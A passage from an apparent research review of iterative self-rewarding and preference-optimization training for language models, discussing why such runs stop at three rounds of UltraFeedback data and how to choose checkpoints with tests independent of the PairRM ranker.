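| Self-rewarding, Llama 2 70B | Responses, judge and prompts | 3 | Third for raw win rate |
| DICE, Zephyr 7B and Llama-3 8B | Responses and judge | 2 | Second for win rate and Arena-Hard |
| ALMA, Llama 3 8B | Responses and prompts | 10 | Tenth for general chat benchmarks |

The methods that use PairRM take a new part of UltraFeedback each round, but from a pool that three rounds exhaust.

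The choice of three rounds seems to be mostly habit. Snorkel AI divided UltraFeedback into thirds, Wu and colleagues used the same division to make their results comparable, and Chen and colleagues took it from them. Computing time is unlikely to have prevented further rounds, since one round of S-SPPO took about 66 minutes on eight GPUs. Several runs were still improving on AlpacaEval when they stopped. SPPO's third round on Llama-3 added 3.6 points, slightly more than its second, and the third round of length-regularized DPO added 8.4 points.

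A fourth round might still not have helped. The DICE results are evidence that a policy that judges itself reaches a limit, and IPO with PairRM was already declining in its second round. Math scores often peaked after one or two rounds while the win rate kept rising, so whether a model is still improving can depend on the test. The limit appears to depend on the judge, the loss and the skill being tested. A run of six or more rounds with PairRM, new prompts each round and an independent judge would locate the limit better than another three-round run.

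The practical solution is to save the models from every round and choose among them with tests that the ranker didn't influence, including one with checkable answers. Wu and colleagues chose their training settings by PairRM's win rates on held-out prompts. Those win rates can't show when to stop, because PairRM ranked the newest model highest every time.
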